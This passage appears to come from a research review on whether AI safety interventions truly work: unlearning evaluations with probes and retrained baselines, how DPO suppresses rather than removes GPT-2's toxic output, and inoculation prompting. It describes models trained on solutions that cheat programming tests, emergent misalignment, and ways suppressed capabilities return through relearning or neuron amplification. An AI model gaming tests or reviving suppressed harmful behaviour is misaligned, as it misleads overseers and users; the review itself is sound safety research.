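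Xu and colleagues came closest to clean erasure with a method that updates only the most influential weights. It cut forget-set accuracy to 37.8% and retain-set accuracy to 55.9%. Relearning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy to only 46.9%, which they call "seemingly irreversible". But the mean PCA distance before relearning was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of a model that had recovered completely. That model had relearned on the forget set, so the difference in recovery may come from the relearning data. In the main experiments, even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. A claim that forgetting is irreversible therefore applies only to the relearning data and budget tested.

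Jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) all failed to restore the collapsed models that relearning restored. These methods make little or no change to the weights, so their failure is poor evidence that the knowledge was erased. Knowledge can also come back after researchers suppress a topic by clamping sparse-autoencoder features (holding them at fixed values while the model runs).

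### A case in which internal measurements agreed with behaviour

Internal measurements do not always contradict the first account. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) wanted a model to forget facts in every language after unlearning in only three. They reasoned that a multilingual model's early layers process the words of a particular language, its middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and its last layers turn that meaning back into a particular language. An edit to the middle layers should then carry over to languages that were not in the unlearning data.

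They used CKA to find layers where translations of the same content have similar activations, and a second measure to exclude layers where activations cluster by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left layers 8 to 23. They fine-tuned the model on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. Then they applied RMU to a single layer, using English, Spanish and Portuguese, to make the model forget the chemistry.

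The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Editing layer 2 removed the chemistry answers, but it also cut accuracy on history and law questions in German, a language not in the unlearning data, from 58% to 1%. Editing layer 30 did almost nothing, leaving English chemistry accuracy at 86%. Editing layer 9 or 16 reduced chemistry accuracy to 2% or less in all seven languages, while accuracy on the German history and law questions was 49% after the layer 9 edit and 56% after the layer 16 edit.

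Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu then used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from intermediate layers. For English chemistry questions, it was 29.4% after fine-tuning. It did not change after the edit to layer 30, but fell to about 1.5% after the edits to the chosen layers. The readings for history and law barely changed, with Hindi at 29.6% compared with 30.1% before. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits removed the knowledge rather than suppressing it at the output.

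The second half of that conclusion is well supported. If the model worked out the right answer and blocked it in the last layer, like the classifiers with frozen features, the answer would still be detectable in its middle layers. The evidence for removal is weaker. The logit lens reads only activations, which RMU scrambles, so chemistry knowledge may remain in the weights of the other layers without being detected. The linear probes on the first RMU models had the same limitation. A better test would be to train the model briefly on unrelated text and check whether the knowledge returns.

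The logit lens results also matched accuracy, both at the chosen layers and at layer 30. This comparison would have been more informative in a model that failed the chemistry questions for a different reason, where the two measurements could have differed.

### Traces that the model may not use

An internal measurement can also overstate how much usable knowledge remains after unlearning. If a probe still detects material the model was trained to forget, but the model cannot use it, it isn't obvious that unlearning has failed.

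Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied text that models can recite, such as the opening of a standard software licence. They trained a probe to distinguish activations for several memorised passages from activations for paraphrases, then tested it on a memorised passage left out of its training. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe at distinguishing two unmemorised paraphrases. The remaining gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 0.30 for Mistral-7B, averaged over layers. The probe apparently detected a general sign of memorisation.

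Weakening this sign at one layer had little effect on Pythia-70M's recall. When Rupa and Andy ablated the probe's direction at the layer where the gap was largest, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still recited the memorised passages, and the probability it gave to each word of them fell by about 11% at most. Later layers partly rebuilt the sign, so the ablation did not remove it everywhere.

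The reverse also happened in two tests, where recall fell but the probe stayed accurate. In a four-layer model trained to recite one sentence, editing a single attention head cut the probability of recall from 1 to about 0.0001, but the probe classified every example correctly. In the other test, a model that had memorised several secrets was trained to imitate one that had not. The trained model almost stopped recalling the secrets, but the probe was 92% accurate on it, compared with at most 66% on the model it imitated.

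Such a trace is poor evidence that the model could recite the passage again, because recall and the trace can change almost independently. The probe also shows only that a passage was memorised, so someone who didn't have the text could not get it from the probe. That may make the trace harmless if the passage is a hazardous recipe. But if it is a medical record, its presence in the training data may itself be private, and someone with access to the activations could detect this even if the model never repeats any of the record.

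Training against a probe can also make the probe misleading. Rupa and Andy's own method, probe-geometry alignment, adds a penalty for each memorised passage and its control:

penalty = (w · [h(memorised) − h(control)])²

Here h is the activation and w is the probe's direction, which the method recalculates during training. The method made the memorised text about 26 times less likely per word in Pythia-70M, with a modest loss on other text. A new probe at the deepest layer then had an accuracy of zero. The information was still there with its sign reversed, because a two-way classifier that is always wrong becomes always right when its labels are swapped. An auditor might mistake the zero accuracy for proof of erasure.

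Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. This correction raises the scores of useless probes too. When they shuffled the labels on Pythia-70M and took the best corrected score from five layers, one shuffle in twenty reached 0.929. They report the same score at the deepest layer for the original model and for three of the unlearned ones. The threshold for a single layer should be somewhat lower than for the best of five, but these scores are at most weak evidence of a surviving trace. The results from the small purpose-built models are more convincing.

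### The original model or a retrained one

An untrained copy of Pythia-70M, with random weights, also produced a gap of 0.19 between memorised passages and controls, compared with 0.32 for the trained model in the same experiment. The untrained copy could not have memorised any passages, so more than half of the trained model's gap cannot come from memory. A probe result needs a baseline from a model without the knowledge.

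The natural baseline for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Gao and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10, and a probe on its features recognised 77% of the pictures in the class the model had never seen. Features learned from ships and birds also help to identify aeroplanes, and the probe is itself trained on examples of the missing class. On CIFAR-100, the probe reached 85% on the retrained model and only 75% on the original. High probe accuracy alone can't show that a model failed to forget a class. The 92.5% after random-label training is still suspicious, but the right comparison is 77%, rather than zero or the 10% expected from guessing.

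This also complicates Gao and colleagues' remedy, which ties each weight vector in the last layer to the average features of its class so that unlearning has to change the features. In one version, probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31%. Gao and colleagues count scores below the retrained model's as better forgetting. But if a model is worse at learning to recognise aeroplanes than one that has never seen any, unlearning has removed more than its knowledge of aeroplanes.

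Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) point out in *Erased, but Not Gone* that comparing the unlearned model only with the original measures how much the model changed, but not whether the change resembles forgetting. They used CKA to compare each unlearned model with ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had retrained without one class, using different random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class |
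|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 27.6% | 0.02 |

SCRUB and Amnesiac are unlearning methods, and their results can be compared with a model retrained without the forgotten class. Retrained models differ from one another, so the highest similarity score an unlearned model can reasonably be expected to reach is about 0.80 rather than 1. SCRUB passes the behavioural test, but on pictures of the forgotten class its features are less like a retrained model's than the original model's were. Amnesiac's features hardly resemble a retrained model's, although they changed far more than SCRUB's, which could suggest thorough erasure if they were compared only with the original's.

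A mismatch with retrained models still does not prove that knowledge survived. UNSIR's low score comes with severe damage to everything else, and Amnesiac's may reflect damage confined to one class. Yong and colleagues prove that a model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one while having different features, and those differences need not contain anything about the forgotten data. They also treat a match with caution, since it means only that their measure detected no difference. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten class and measured how long accuracy took to reach 90%. They report that models with mismatched features recovered faster.

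Even with a retrained baseline, the result can depend on small statistical choices. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, trained small networks on ten datasets of ordinary records, such as income and heart disease, and then made them forget between 1% and 10% of the records. For each record, they measured the cosine similarity between its activation in the unlearned model and in a retrained model that had started from the same random weights. Their main score is

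M₂ = mean similarity of forgotten records − median similarity of retained records.

A negative score means that the unlearned and retrained models differ more in where they place forgotten records than in where they place typical retained records. Four unlearning methods passed the standard output tests on average, yet M₂ was negative for all of them at all three forget-set sizes, and significantly negative in ten of the twelve cases. The differences were tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.005. When Cosma and Finke replaced the median with the mean, the number of significant cases in a simpler test fell from twelve to three, and five scores changed sign. They acknowledge that they have not shown a practical risk when outsiders see only a classifier's outputs.

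The second score doesn't require a retrained model. It measures whether forgotten records lie unusually close to retained ones inside the unlearned model, and its expected value is 0.5. Scores on some datasets were higher, up to about 0.6, but they were also higher in models retrained without the records. Without that comparison, an effect of the data's structure could have been mistaken for remaining knowledge of the records.

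Developers can't retrain a large language model ten times to check one deletion, but they can keep a copy from before it learned particular facts. The multilingual experiment includes a rough version of this baseline. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 12% of the English chemistry questions correctly, and after the edit to layer 16 it got none right. The edited model still answered 79% of the English history and law questions correctly, so it could still answer questions of this kind. A chemistry score below the untaught model's fits scrambled activations better than a return to the model's state before it was taught the facts. A copy fine-tuned only on history and law would be a fairer baseline, because it would have learned how to answer the questions without being taught the chemistry.

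## How preference training reduces toxic output

Developers usually use preference training when they want to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows, for example to stop it from insulting people. The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one closely studied case, researchers based their explanation of the improvement from the start on measurements of the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. Later measurements indicated that this explanation accounts for less than a quarter of the effect.

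### Direct preference optimisation

The method in that case was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected continuation y⁻. To reduce toxicity, x might be the start of an encyclopaedia sentence, y⁺ a civil way to finish it and y⁻ an abusive one. If π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

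L = −E[ log σ( β·(log P − log N) ) ]

P = π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)

N = π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)

P is how many times more likely the civil continuation has become since training began, and N is the same ratio for the abusive one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in P and N. At the start, P and N both equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model doubles the probability of the civil text and halves that of the abusive text, the loss falls to about 0.63.

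Only the ratio of P to N matters. A model that makes the civil text half as likely and the abusive text an eighth as likely gets the same loss, 0.63. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the probabilities of both responses often do fall during DPO. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out the gradient, which weights each pair by 1 − σ(β·(log P − log N)), so a pair has less influence once P is much larger than N. The loss has no term for toxicity, and many different internal changes could lower it.

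### Toxic vectors that DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference training changes the internals of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They first trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic online comments from harmless ones using the last layer's activations. The probe was right 94% of the time, and they took its weights as a direction, W, representing toxicity.

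They then looked for neurons that write in this direction. Like Hong and colleagues in their unlearning study, they treated an MLP layer's output as a sum of value vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by its neuron's activation mᵢ. That activation is

mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

The key vector kᵢ determines which residual-stream vectors x activate the neuron, and g is a fixed non-linear function. The value vector closest in direction to W made "garbage", "trash" and several swear words more likely. Lee and colleagues treated the 128 value vectors closest to W as the toxic ones.

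An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers use the average score in the same way as a firing rate. GPT-2 averaged 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer during generation lowered this to 0.305, so these vectors can affect the output.

DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208. The civil halves of the training pairs were the model's ordinary continuations, and the abusive halves were generated by using the probe to push its activations towards toxicity. Lee and colleagues found that training barely changed the weights, and each toxic value vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons they plotted were less active, because the residual stream had shifted away from the region that activates them. They traced this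 shift to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers, and concluded that DPO learns an offset that bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing that ability.

To test whether DPO had removed the model's ability to produce toxic text, the researchers took the DPO model and multiplied the key vectors of seven of its most toxic neurons by ten, which makes those neurons respond much more strongly. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This is good evidence that DPO had suppressed the ability rather than removed it.

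Amplifying the toxic neurons tenfold brings back toxic output, which is good evidence that they can still produce it but weaker evidence that quieting them caused the improvement. The amplification could raise toxicity even if training had lowered it in some other way. Lee and colleagues looked inside the model and intervened on it, which is more than most researchers do when explaining a safety intervention. But they did not measure how much of the fall in toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 came from the neurons in their explanation.

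### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues made that measurement on GPT-2 in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024) and extended it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). The 2025 paper, co-written by Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, calls that study's explanation incomplete.

They used activation patching. They ran the original model but set the toxic neurons' activations to the averages that the same neurons had after DPO, and left everything else alone. If DPO works by quietening these neurons, this change should make the original model nearly as civil as the DPO model. The share explained is

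(toxicity before DPO − toxicity with the patch) / (toxicity before DPO − toxicity after DPO).

The 2025 paper uses a different toxicity classifier, so its scores for GPT-2 differ from Lee's. GPT-2 scored 0.545 before DPO, 0.210 after it, and 0.465 with the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons patched:

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 24%

For Llama-3.1-8B the three scores were 0.496, 0.241 and 0.488:

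(0.496 − 0.488) / (0.496 − 0.241) = 0.008 / 0.255 ≈ 3%

The share was about 2% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. The Llama result, a difference of 0.008, could easily be noise. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if its value vector promotes at least one recognisably toxic word. That left 59 neurons in GPT-2, which explained 20% of the effect, and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models, which explained 2% or less.

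Average activations only roughly approximate the real ones, so the patch might have understated these neurons' effect. An experiment in the 2024 paper makes this less likely. Yang and colleagues completely silenced Lee's 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 by setting their activations to zero. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.409, a drop equal to 18% of DPO's effect.

They also estimated each neuron's contribution without patching, by calculating how much less it writes along the toxicity direction after DPO:

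Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · W / ‖W‖

The primes mark values after DPO, and a positive Δ means that the neuron now contributes less toxicity. Only 36 of the 128 toxic neurons had positive activations before DPO, so only these could be dampened. They accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction in this projection, yet patching them reproduced 18% of the fall in the toxicity score.

Both figures can be right, because the projection measures only what a neuron writes directly along W, while patching also captures the neuron's influence on later layers. The toxicity score also need not fall in proportion to the projection. A statement such as "these neurons explain 5% of the effect" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which effect.

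### Four groups of neurons

If the toxic neurons explain so little, something else must produce most of the improvement. Yang and colleagues applied the projection formula to every MLP neuron. The value vectors had barely changed, so nearly all the differences came from the activations. After DPO, 58% of GPT-2's neurons and 52% to 53% of the larger models' neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction, while the rest wrote more.

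Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxic output after DPO into four groups, based on the direction of each neuron's value vector and whether its activation was positive or negative before training.

| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | positive | lower |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | more negative |
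| AP | away from toxicity | positive | higher |
| AN | away from toxicity | negative | less negative |

The activation functions in these models let a neuron that is nearly off keep a small negative value. A neuron in the AN group multiplies an anti-toxic vector by a negative number, so it adds a little toxicity, and it adds less as its activation moves towards zero. In GPT-2, 87% of all MLP neurons have negative activations, so many tiny contributions can add up. Lee and colleagues' explanation covered only neurons in the TP group.

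Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the original models, adding one at a time. Their toxicity scores give these shares of DPO's effect:

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic-aligned | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| TP | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| TP and AN | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| TP, AN and TN | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

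The paper's appendix gives a slightly higher toxicity score for Mistral after DPO. Using that score would raise Mistral's shares a little, to 129% for all four groups.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO works through small shifts across most of the network's MLP neurons, which together steer each layer away from toxicity. The results clearly support part of this, since the neurons most aligned with toxicity are far too few to account for the effect. The four neuron groups provide less evidence than they seem to. Yang and colleagues report that each group's activations shift in accordance with its orientation to the toxicity direction, but they had selected these neurons because they wrote less toxicity after DPO. If its value vector stays the same, a neuron whose vector points towards toxicity can write less toxicity only if its activation falls, and one whose vector points away can do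 so only if its activation rises, so the reported pattern follows from how the neurons were selected.

Random shifts would produce similar groups. In Llama, about half of all neurons start with negative activations, and each group holds about a quarter of the selected neurons, as expected by chance. Across all four models, the correlation between a neuron's activation shift and its alignment with the toxicity probe was between 0.001 and 0.004. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. A slight imbalance over hundreds of thousands of neurons might still be enough to lower toxicity, particularly if later layers amplify it. A useful control would be to add random shifts of the same size to the original model's activations, keep only those that reduce the projection, and measure how far toxicity falls.

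### Shares above 100%

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity in GPT-2 and Mistral by more than DPO did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the patch leaving out the neurons whose changes raised toxicity. Suppose training makes half the neurons lower a toxicity score by a total of 10 points and the other half raise it by 6. The net reduction is 4 points, but copying only the changes in the first half lowers the score by 10, which is 250% of the net reduction.

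They checked this by patching only the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO, and toxicity rose in all four models. In GPT-2 it rose from 0.545 to 0.853, but the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of that rise may come from general damage. Gemma gives clearer evidence because its toxicity rose from 0.488 to 0.686 without its text prediction getting worse.

The Gemma results also show why one can't add these shares together. The helpful neurons' share is 94%, and the harmful neurons' share is −81%. If the effects added up, all the MLP neurons together would account for only about an eighth of what DPO did, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as the attention layers. Alternatively, the neurons' effects may depend on one another. The 2024 experiments on GPT-2 support this second explanation. Patching TP alone reproduced 48% of DPO's effect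 and AN alone 18%, but patching both reproduced 87%. In Mistral, patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons lowered toxicity more than patching the whole TP group of about 70,000.

Making this change to GPT-2's toxic neurons alone, in the original model, produces 24% of the improvement. This does not mean that other neurons account for the remaining 76%. Patching every MLP neuron at once would have measured the MLP layers' total share directly, but Yang and colleagues did not do this.

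A patched model can also match the DPO model on toxicity but differ from it in other ways. Patching all four groups in GPT-2 reduced the overlap between its continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas DPO left it almost unchanged at 0.195. DPO made Llama noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but the patch did not. The patch also holds each neuron at a constant value for every prompt, so some of the fall in toxicity could come from this freezing rather than from DPO's activation values. Freezing the same neurons at their pre-DPO averages would test this.

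In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked neurons by how much their activations changed during DPO, in either direction, and took the top 20,000, between 3% and 6% of the total. For each new token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far and copied these neurons' activations into the pre-DPO model, rather than setting them to constant values. On their main safety test, this reproduced 102% of DPO's effect in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 81% in Gemma-7B. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

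Chen and colleagues' version of DPO could change the model only by rescaling MLP activations, so the whole effect had to pass through the neurons they were studying. They also trained against harmful answers in general, not just toxic language. These differences may explain why their result seems to conflict with the claim that DPO's effect needs shifts across most neurons. Still, the result exposes a gap in Yang and colleagues' evidence, which shows that 256 neurons are too few and that about half of all neurons are enough, or nearly enough. A few thousand neurons with large shifts might do almost as well.

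More recent work has made neuron patching stricter. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, compares each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons. It then repeats the search to find backup neurons, which can take over when a researcher disables the first ones. If a neuron has backups, a single round of patching could understate its normal role. This could be true of the toxic neurons in GPT-2.

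### Reproducing an effect without explaining it

Yang and colleagues then built a method that lowers toxicity without DPO. It takes the neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe, reduces the activation of those that point towards toxicity and raises it in those that point away. Changing the top 55% of neurons by 1% reduced toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2, compared with 0.210 after DPO, and to 0.241 in Llama, the same as after DPO. The edited Gemma and Mistral models had lower toxicity scores than their DPO versions. A second version of the method replaces the probe with a direction calculated from five toxic words and five friendly ones, and gives similar results if it edits somewhat more neurons.

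This may be a useful safety method, since it requires no training or preference pairs. Yang and colleagues also say it validates their understanding of DPO, which is harder to accept. The edit moves every chosen neuron away from toxicity, whereas DPO's shifts had almost no correlation with toxicity. The sizes also differ. DPO shifted Mistral's activations by an average of 16.7%, while an edit of 1% lowered toxicity further. Most of DPO's changes to Mistral's activations were apparently unnecessary for reducing toxicity, so we can't learn why DPO made them from a method that leaves them out.

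Cruder interventions also come close to DPO's toxicity score. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer reproduces 70% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 63% in Llama. Each of these methods shows that a certain change is enough to lower toxicity, but at most one of them can resemble what DPO does, and the toxicity score isn't enough to tell which.

The same problem arises in training for mathematical reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single vector, added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, closed more than half the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. The vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points. Even so, it seems unlikely that full training mainly teaches a model to start with that word.

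DPO can also change an internal quantity that may not control the behaviour. *The Value Axis* (2026) studies a direction that appears to encode whether a model is on the right track. Researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular word. After training, the preferred word ranked highest along this direction more often in 44 of the models, and the average increase across all 50 was 15 percentage points. But steering a word along the direction in the user's prompt did not make the model choose that word more often. This test steered only words in the prompt, so the direction might still matter at other points in the computation.

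Raina and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, offer a rival account of DPO, describing its effect as one steering vector for the whole network. They report that a single direction dominates the changes in the upper layers, and argue that DPO teaches models how to act aligned without changing what they believe. A single direction fits the offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream. It is also compatible with thousands of small neuron shifts, because the residual stream adds them into one vector. The steering-vector and neuron-shift accounts conflict only if that vector differs greatly from one prompt to another.

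Part of the case for a single vector is mathematical. For two possible next tokens, the gap in log-probability is

log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = h(x) · (e₊ − e₋),

where h(x) is the model's final activation and e₊ and e₋ are the output vectors for the two tokens. Training that widens the gap therefore pushes h(x) along e₊ − e₋. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that this direction depends on the pair of tokens. A pair that prefers "friend" to "idiot" pushes one way, and a pair that prefers "work" to "trash" pushes another. A common direction for all examples follows only with a further approximation, which may hold for small changes near the original model. For longer texts, the formula is exact only at the first token where the two continuations differ.

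Researchers could test the single-vector account by averaging DPO's shift in activations over one set of prompts and subtracting that average from the DPO model's activations on another set. If toxicity and the model's other next-token probabilities both returned to their pre-DPO levels on the new prompts, one vector would account for most of what DPO did. If only toxicity returned, the vector would be one more way to control toxicity, like the seven key vectors that Lee and colleagues scaled up.

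## Why inoculation prompting suppresses a trait

DPO changes a habit that a model already has. Developers use inoculation prompting to stop a model from picking up a bad habit during fine-tuning, when the same data also teach something useful. For example, a collection of programming solutions may teach a model to write Python but also to cheat, by writing code that passes the visible test without solving the problem. Finding and rewriting every such solution would take a lot of work, so developers leave the solutions unchanged and, in each training prompt, instruct the model to cheat. When they later use the model without that instruction, it cheats less than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

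Two teams published this method in October 2025. Both suggested that training puts little pressure on the model to learn cheating as a general habit, because the instruction already makes it cheat. Later work raised a less reassuring possibility: the model may learn to cheat, but cheat mainly when a prompt resembles the ones in training. Either explanation fits a low rate of cheating on ordinary prompts.

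### The first results

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. The team then repeated the training with a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) that read "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the new model answered in English but still often in capitals. Training with an instruction to capitalise instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

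Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. When every training example included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code. Training on data about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some misalignment, even though the data sound harmless. The same prompt worked there too. Tan and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 50 for alignment, rather than the usual 30, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

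Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. In one, every programming solution in the training data cheated, and the instruction was to write code that works only on the provided test case. With two of the four instructions they tried, Qwen2-7B solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because a model learns to write valid code even from cheating solutions. The other settings covered agreement with users' wrong answers, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxic replies on Reddit. In each, some instructions reduced the bad habit while largely preserving the useful skill. The wording mattered, though, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers but was much less effective when "Behave" was changed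 to "Respond".

### Less pressure to learn the trait

Fine-tuning changes a model only as far as its answers differ from the training data. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, cheating solutions give it little new to learn, and Wichers and colleagues argue that this removes the pressure to make cheating a general habit. They also sketch the idea as an equation. In simplified notation,

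T_after − T_before = k·(T_data − T_prompt)

T_before and T_after are the rates at which the model shows the trait without the instruction, before and after training. T_data is the trait's rate in the training responses, and T_prompt is the original model's rate when it receives the instruction. The equation assumes that training continues until the model's rate with the instruction has changed from T_prompt to T_data. The factor k is the fraction of this change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

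Suppose every training answer is in Spanish, the original model never uses Spanish unasked, and k is 1. Without an instruction, training raises the rate of Spanish from 0% to 100%. With an instruction that already produces Spanish 95% of the time, the model has only 5 percentage points left to learn, so the rate on ordinary prompts rises to 5%.

The equation implies that the instructions that most strongly elicit the trait from the original model will suppress it best. For each of their instructions, including neutral and irrelevant ones, Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly it elicited the trait with how well it later suppressed it. The correlation was 0.57 in two tests, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 in a fourth.

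Tan and colleagues found further evidence that the meaning of the instruction matters. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, but a nearly identical placebo that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that it speaks Spanish when its name is Bob. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

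How well an instruction elicits a trait before training doesn't always predict how well it suppresses the trait afterwards. None of the instructions made the Qwen2-7B base model cheat before training, yet several reduced cheating afterwards. Wichers and colleagues point out that a base model follows instructions poorly, which explains why the instructions didn't elicit cheating but not why they reduced it. Conversely, three instructions that made Gemma-2B agree with users' wrong answers did little to stop it from learning to do so.

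A stranger exception comes from Tan and colleagues' work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from apparently unrelated data. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers generated by a copy told to love owls. The model then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 25% of answers, up from about 10%. Training with an instruction to hate owls prevented this increase, while training with an instruction to love birds did not. The instruction to hate owls can't have worked by requesting the trait, because it requests the opposite. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learns to give the word "owl" more prominence, which an instruction to love or hate owls would already do.

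None of these experiments measured the gradients during training, so the evidence for reduced pressure is indirect.

### Conditionalisation

The rate on ordinary prompts can also stay low because k is small. Suppose each training prompt opens with a fact about honey instead of a request for Spanish. The original model has no reason to respond in Spanish, so it has all 100 points to learn. If it learns to use Spanish mainly after that fact, k might be 0.05, and the rate on ordinary prompts again rises to only 5%. This is conditionalisation, and it gives the same test result as a good inoculation prompt with k = 1.

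The two models would differ in their other habits. If the training answers were also in capitals, the model with the Spanish instruction would learn to use capitals everywhere, while the model with the honey fact would use them, like Spanish, mainly after that fact. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for GPT-4.1 mini by comparing changes in eight traits, such as playfulness and confidence, with and without the instruction. They found that k was close to 1 throughout, though a little lower for large changes. This is evidence against strong conditionalisation, but only for one model and a few style instructions.

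Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested the rival explanation in seven setups taken from the two original papers. They replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." If an irrelevant prompt suppresses a trait, the suppression can't be due to a request for the trait. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings of it, which gives the model less of a fixed pattern to associate its behaviour with. The table gives their ratings of the evidence.

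| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress a trait | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait | Fixed inoculation prompt reduces both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Exploiting grading rules | moderate | strong | strong |
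| Cheating on programming tests | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Toxic replies on Reddit | moderate | inconclusive | moderate |

The first row is the clearest case. Riché and Warncke trained a model on playful answers in French, with a fixed instruction to be playful, and wanted it to learn only the French. The instruction suppressed both traits. A request for playfulness would hardly make a model write French, so reduced pressure to learn French probably does not explain why that trait was suppressed. Replacing the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness.

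In the second row, irrelevant prompts had the opposite effect: Spanish and capitals carried over to ordinary conversation more with the prompts than without them. On new maths questions like those in training, the prompts made no difference. A fixed prompt therefore doesn't always cause conditionalisation. The programming setup was inconclusive because the researchers had trouble reproducing the original experiment and found no statistically significant emergent misalignment to suppress.

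The results on emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. In the insecure-code setup, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced misalignment, and so did training with the model's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant," though neither change has anything to do with evil. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt eliminated its benefit in this setup and most of its benefit in the setup on exploiting grading rules. This may mean that the benefit came from conditionalisation. It may also mean, as Riché and Warncke acknowledge, that varied prompts inoculate less well.

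A loss of the wanted trait is not conclusive either. In a test by Wichers and colleagues, an instruction to be playful also stopped a model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had probably supplied some of the empathy too. In the extreme case, the instruction describes everything the data teach, and the model has almost nothing left to learn. Riché and Warncke note that some of the inoculation prompts in their medical and coding setups are like this.

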